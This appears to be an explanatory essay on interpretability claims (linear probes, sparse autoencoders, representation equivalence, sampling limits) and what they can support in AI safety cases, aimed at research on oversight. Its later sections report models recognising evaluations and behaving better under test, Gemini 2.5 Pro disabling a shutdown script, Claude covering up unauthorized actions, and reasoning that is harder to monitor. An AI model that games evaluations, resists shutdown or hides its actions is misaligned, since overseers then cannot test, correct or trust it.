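Suppose the gender neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb number is −1 for both, since both words are singular. Negative verb numbers produce "is" and positive ones produce "are". A linear map can rewrite the two numbers as their sum and their difference. For "man" the sum is −4 and the difference is −2. For "woman" the sum is 2. If we give "man" the sum from "woman" and keep its own difference, the gender number becomes 0 and the verb number becomes 2. The model then outputs "the man are" because the map mixed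 two numbers that the model keeps separate, even though it looks as if the model used gender to choose the verb.

*Parasite Features* reports that a standard search method finds false features of this kind in real pretrained models, on tasks involving grammar and two-digit addition. This matters for lie detection, where researchers often treat a successful intervention as proof that a model uses a direction. Researchers still need to intervene, but the intervention can succeed because of a connection that their own map created.

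### Reading too much into an exception

A method can still work after the strong claim behind it has failed, and some people make the mistake of abandoning it. The circular representation of weekdays is evidence against the claim that every feature is a single direction, but Engels and colleagues found it with a sparse autoencoder, which looks for single directions. Linear probes also detect harmful requests well, whether or not other features are linear. Lee and colleagues distinguish theorems that assume the linear representation hypothesis from experiments that use it only to justify a linear method. If the hypothesis fails in some setting, the theorems no longer apply there. The experimental results remain valid observations about the models tested, though a non-linear method might have found more.

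One exception does not refute a general tendency. "Networks represent features as directions" has the same form as "dogs have four legs", which remains true although some dogs have three. Philosophers call such sentences generics. They are useful but easy to misread, because they don't specify how many cases they cover. People accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although only a small share of mosquitoes do. In experiments published in 2010, the psychologist Andrei Cimpian and colleagues found that people accept generics on fairly weak evidence but then take them to apply to nearly every case. In the same way, people can turn a finding about many features into a premise about all of them without meaning to.

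Scientists often protect a general claim with the phrase "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. For example, a higher price reduces demand, other things being equal, even though some luxury goods sell better when they cost more. Such a claim has content only if its defenders can state, at least roughly and in advance, which other things matter. Otherwise they could dismiss any counterexample. Merullo and colleagues came close to stating such a condition when they tied linear formulas for factual relations to how often the related items occur together in the training text. A non-linear relation between rarely paired items is therefore consistent with their account, but a clear exception among very common pairs would count against it.

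## How to state the weaker claims and what they still support

Most claims about the inside of a network lack a condition like the one Merullo and colleagues gave. For example, "The model represents danger as a direction" doesn't specify which model, where in the model the direction is, what counts as danger or how accurate the direction has to be. Anyone who uses the claim in a safety argument has to fill in these details, and two people may fill them in differently.

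### One claim written out in full

Lee and colleagues want each claim of linear representation to concern a single feature and to specify:

- a model $M$
- a location $l$ inside it, where an input $x$ produces the activation $h_M^{(l)}(x)$
- a distribution $D$ of inputs, from which the test examples come
- the feature, which consists of a set of possible values, a rule $y(x)$ that gives the true value for each input, a measure of error $\ell$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$

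This is the local reading with the model and the location written in. The model represents the feature linearly if some weights $W$ and constants $b$ read it off the activation with a small enough average error:

$$\exists\, W,b:\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\ell\big(W h_M^{(l)}(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose a company wants to claim that its chat model represents whether a request is dangerous. The claim has to be about one release with fixed weights, because further training would change the activations. The company might locate the representation at the 15th of 28 layers, at the last token of the request. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probes worked best at that depth. The company has to name the token as well as the layer, since some newer probes combine activations from many tokens. If the data are requests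 that users sent in English last month, the claim does not cover requests in Welsh.

The possible values are "dangerous" and "harmless", and the rule might be to use the value that at least two of three trained reviewers choose. Without such a rule, two studies can use the same name for different features. Lee and colleagues give gender as an example. One study tested whether a model's activations could be shifted from "king" to "queen", while another looked for gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". Evidence that one of these features is linear is not evidence about the other.

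The simplest measure of error counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so a tolerance of 0.02 means the probe must be right at least 98 per cent of the time. But if only one request in 100 is dangerous, a probe that ignores the activation and labels every request harmless is right 99 per cent of the time. The company's claim would then be true of any model, even an untrained one. Testing on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless requests solves this, because that probe would be wrong half the time.

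The probe also has to be tested on examples it wasn't trained on. If each activation has 4,000 entries, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, on up to 4,001 examples.

Some researchers instead test whether a feature can be read more accurately than chance, which is a much weaker standard. On 10,000 balanced examples, a probe that is right 52 per cent of the time almost certainly beats chance, but nobody could use it to find dangerous requests. When researchers set a tolerance, they have to state how accurate the reading must be.

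### Reading a feature and using it

The formula covers only reading the feature. For the claim that the model also uses it, Lee and colleagues require a specified intervention $\mathcal I$ that replaces the activation $h$ with $\mathcal I(h)$ and changes the model's output as a change in the feature itself would. A common choice is $\mathcal I(h)=h+\alpha v$, which adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$.

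The company could add its "danger" direction to the activations for 500 harmless requests. If the model refused 10 of them before the change and 450 after it, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction, provided that adding random directions of the same length had no such effect. However, the definition sets no tolerance for this part, so before running the test, the company has to choose a second threshold for how many refusals are enough.

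Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt a stricter standard with three conditions. The activation must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it when the input lacks the property must make the model more likely to treat the input as having it. An activation can meet the third condition without meeting the second. For example, if a model has two routes for recognising danger, blocking one may change nothing, even though adding a false signal to it still causes refusals. A developer who hopes to make a model safer by deleting a direction therefore needs the removal test in particular.

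Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that people can interpret a network only to some degree of precision, and that the right degree depends on what they want to do. Steering or monitoring a model may need less precision than a guarantee. In the example, a 2 per cent error rate might be fine for choosing which requests a person should review, but across a million requests it means 20,000 mistakes.

### Which changes of coordinates count

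Researchers often make claims about angles, for instance that two concepts are perpendicular or that a probe points the same way as a steering direction. Yao and colleagues show that such claims must also specify which changes of coordinates leave the representation the same. They call this representation equivalence.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and we multiply the first neuron's output by 3 and divide the next layer's weights on that output by 3. The network still gives the same answer to every input, but some of the geometry changes.

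| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for one input | (4, 2) | (12, 2) |
| Steering direction for concept A | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Steering direction for concept B | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Angle between the two steering directions | 90° | 37° |
| Probe weights for concept A | (1, 1) | (⅓, 1) |
| Probe's reading of the activation | 6 | 6 |
| Angle between A's probe and A's steering direction | 0° | 53° |

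The probe's reading stays at 6 because its first weight shrinks by the same factor as the activation's first entry grows. A steering direction has to grow with the activation, so the probe and the steering direction for concept A start as the same pair of numbers and end up 53 degrees apart. This change makes no difference to what the network does, yet someone who had called A and B "independent" because they were perpendicular would have to withdraw the claim.

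Yao and colleagues distinguish three sets of changes that a claim might have to survive:

- Any reversible linear change, with or without a shift, preserves what a linear probe can read, provided that the probe includes a constant. It also preserves whether points lie on a line or in a plane.
- Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling also preserve angles between directions and the order of distances, so every item keeps its nearest neighbours.
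- Rotations, reflections and shifts without any rescaling preserve lengths too.

Claims about the strength of steering belong in the last group. Adding a vector of length 5 changes an activation of length 50 by a tenth of its length, but an activation of length 200 by only a fortieth. Activations in language models tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same steering strength can produce a smaller relative change in later layers.

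A claim is stronger if it survives a larger set of changes. Researchers can't always make a claim valid by choosing a small set, because the network's design may already allow other changes. Attention layers compare words by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, entry by entry and adding up the results. A query of (1, 1) and a key of (2, 3) give 5. Tripling the first entry of every query and dividing the first entry of every key by 3 gives (3, 1) and (⅔, 3), which also give 5. This changes the angles between keys without changing what the model computes. Yao and colleagues discuss a method called KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys that point in similar directions. KeyDiff could discard the keys for different words in two networks that compute exactly the same function. It may still work well, but the angles can't explain how the model works.

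The hypothesis that large models converge also depends on this choice. Huh and colleagues compared models on 1,024 captioned images, and many language models have more than 4,000 entries in each activation. If any linear change counted as the same representation, almost any two models that wide would match perfectly on those images, because a linear map would have enough weights to turn one set of activations into the other. If only rotations and shifts counted, models with different designs would hardly ever match. Yao and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its defenders say which changes they allow. The neighbour score allows rotation and uniform rescaling, so the evidence supports convergence in that sense at most.

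Yao and colleagues accept that the angles inside a trained network are facts about that network, since training produces one particular set of weights. But they say researchers should check that the angles are stable across training runs before claiming anything more general. This check matters little for a company that uses a fixed probe on a fixed model, but much more if the company argues that it can delete the "deception" direction without harming helpfulness because that direction is perpendicular to the "helpfulness" direction.

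### What a clean sample leaves open

Lee and colleagues' definition covers one feature, but a safety team may want to make a claim about a whole list of features. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million. Inspecting them all at a minute each would take one person about 280 years of full-time work, so a team would naturally inspect a sample.

Suppose the team draws 300 features at random and all of them pass a test, such as whether the written description predicts which new texts activate the feature. If a share $p$ of the list would fail, the chance that 300 random features all pass is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

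$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The team can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of 34 million features is 340,000, so about that many could still fail to match their descriptions. If the test passes half of the bad features by mistake, the limit doubles to about 680,000.

A larger sample lowers the limit, but no practical sample size can guarantee that the list has no bad features. If only one feature on the list is bad, the team has to inspect 95 per cent of the list, or 32.3 million features, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling can support a claim about most features with little work, but it saves almost no work for a claim about all of them.

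The calculation does not apply to features missing from the list, because they could not have been drawn. Amodei estimates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion, 966 million are not on the list, and all of them could fail the test even though the 300 sampled features passed. The team also cannot assume that missing features resemble the ones it found. An autoencoder gains little by using an entry for something that rarely occurs, so rare features are more likely to be missing.

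To get round this, the team could instead draw 300 of the model's answers at random and check whether the listed features account for each one. An important missing feature would then show up as an answer that the listed features don't account for. But the 1 per cent limit would apply to answers, so the check would reveal little about something the model does once in a million conversations.

### The six claims restated

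For each hypothesis, the table gives a weaker version that present evidence can support and the part of the safety argument it still supports. Where "stated" or "named" appears in the middle column, researchers have to supply the detail.

| Strong reading | Weaker statement | Safety conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature is a direction with one meaning, and a list can contain them all. | A list of directions reconstructs a stated share of the activations at a named layer, and a random sample of its entries passed a stated test. | Searching the list can reveal dangerous features. Finding none makes them less likely but does not rule them out. |
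| One direction marks every kind of deception. | In a named model, a probe at a named layer catches a stated share of certain kinds of lie, at a stated false-alarm rate. | The probe can help people choose which replies to review. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of honesty on kinds of lie nobody has tested. |
| Every capable mind has the concepts that people have, including human values. | Models that learn from human data form close counterparts of many human concepts. For a named concept, the match holds on stated cases. | Developers have a reason to look for a concept to aim an AI at. They still have to test the match, especially on plans that the AI ranks highest. |
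| Separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. | Networks with similar designs and data often share general methods, and a fitted map can carry some tools between named models. | Earlier findings suggest what to look for in a new model. The team has to measure error rates again. |
| All capable models converge on one picture of reality. | On stated data, more capable language and vision models tend to agree more about broad categories, allowing for rotation and uniform rescaling. | Broad human categories are a sensible first guess about what a somewhat stronger model of the same kind contains. |
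| Training finds the simplest goal that fits the data. | Most network designs in common use favour simple functions from inputs to outputs, by a stated measure of simplicity. | Where two rules fit the training data, developers should test which one the model learned. Simplicity alone gives no reliable probability of scheming. |

The argument about lie detection is weakened least, because people can use a probe as a filter without assuming a universal direction. Researchers at FAR.AI have already made a weaker claim of this kind. They reported their probe's catch rate specifically for one model's denials to business customers, so the probe's failure with free-tier users did not contradict the claim.

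The argument about scheming loses the most when its claim is weakened. The strong claim was a forecast about models that don't exist yet, but the weaker one concerns a different kind of simplicity from the one the forecast needs. Forecasting scheming still requires evidence about how training shapes goals.

### Strong hypotheses as research bets

There is a good case against stating everything this carefully. A team that tested 1,000 features at 30 locations on five datasets would have 150,000 claims about one model. When the developer released the next model, those claims would describe a system that fewer and fewer people used. Lee and colleagues themselves say that researchers face an endless series of validations, since there may be infinitely many fine-grained features.

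A list of local results also gives little guidance about what to try next. Researchers can look for counterexamples to the claim that "every feature is a direction," and the circles and the onion code attracted attention because they seemed to contradict it. The cautious claim that "models often represent features in a roughly linear way" rules out almost nothing. Lee and colleagues call such slogan-like uses of the hypothesis "not even wrong," a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

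Claims that state general conditions can avoid both problems. The condition from Merullo and colleagues, for example, yields a falsifiable prediction about the next model as well as the current one. With more claims of this kind, researchers would not have to start again with every release.

Strong hypotheses are still useful where such conditions are unknown, as long as people treat them as bets. Suppose ten researchers each spend a year on a hypothesis that has a 20 per cent chance of being right and would save the field 100 years of work if it were. On average, they save 20 years of work for the ten they put in, so the project is worthwhile even though it will probably fail.

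The same hypothesis would be useless as a premise in an assurance argument, which tries to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often call the written form of such an argument a safety case. If it depends on a premise with a 20 per cent chance of being true, it can't give anyone much confidence. Even fairly likely premises are a problem in combination. The plan to rule out deception by listing every feature needs four. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four were true would be

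$$0.9^4\approx 0.66.$$

A team can use an unproven belief about neural networks to decide what to build, then base its safety case on tests of what it built. For example, a team might train a linear probe because it believes that a model represents deception as a direction in its activations. The safety case should then cite how often the probe caught deception in tests, since that result doesn't depend on whether the belief was true.

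Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a much broader bet called Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, which would include today's neural networks. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, but they think interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form is. The weak form is therefore a reasonable basis for funding the research, but a poor one for guaranteeing that a model is safe, since the part people can't understand might be what makes it dangerous.

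### How practice has moved

The leading teams now rely less on the strong readings than they once did. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. His goal is for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. These aims are ambitious, but neither requires detecting every problem. In the same essay, he also suggests that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training), which would require something close to a strong reading.

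In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind review much of a year spent on sparse autoencoders. They had judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations while using few features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a given score meant for safety or how low the error had to be. They learned more by testing a falsifiable prediction, that classifiers built on autoencoders would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. The prediction mostly failed, but autoencoders did help people discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's hidden goal.

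The team now recommends "proxy tasks", measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for safety problems researchers can't yet study directly. Its main example is from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's misbehaviour rate on existing alignment tests had fallen to 0 per cent, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is an evaluation" from its activations, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) draws on this case, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of strategy.

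The researchers needed to assume only that, in one model and on one set of tests, subtracting this direction makes the model behave more as it would if it did not suspect a test. They did not need to assume that every feature is a direction. The result was still important because it showed that a score of zero could not count as evidence of safety. The 8 per cent figure is a less reliable estimate of how the model behaves in ordinary use, since the intervention only partly removed the problem.

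In some cases the team needed no hypothesis about activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Nanda's stated aim has also become more modest. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises it as picking up 90 per cent of the concepts a model is using 90 per cent of the time, and filling the gaps with other techniques. Such a tool could be very useful if its gaps are random. If a harmful plan involved five concepts, the tool would detect each one about 81 per cent of the time and would almost never miss all five. If the gaps are systematic, all five could be among the concepts the tool never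 detects.

In 2026, developers' system cards, which describe how a company tested a particular model before release, gave new reasons to look inside models. Lindsey cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that the model was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings strengthen the argument for reading activations, but they don't show that anyone can yet read them well enough to support a safety case. Claims in Lee and colleagues' form would fit well in a system card, because each card covers one model and the developer has to write a new one for the next.

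Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. An investigator who wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted needs a claim about only that model on that occasion, so it doesn't matter if the next model works differently. But the investigator must still show that the model used the feature in question.

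Critics worry that this approach will stop researchers from finding anything deeper. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that researchers who ask in advance how their work will help are less likely to make major discoveries, and doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said how theirs would. The DeepMind team accepts that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simpler ones that don't use the model's internals, the surviving methods will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

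The DeepMind team partly answers this objection by allowing a proxy task to be any falsifiable prediction that follows from a proposed explanation. The objection still partly holds, because a team that measures only catch rates can find out that its probe has stopped working on a new model, but will have little idea why or which kind of probe to try next.
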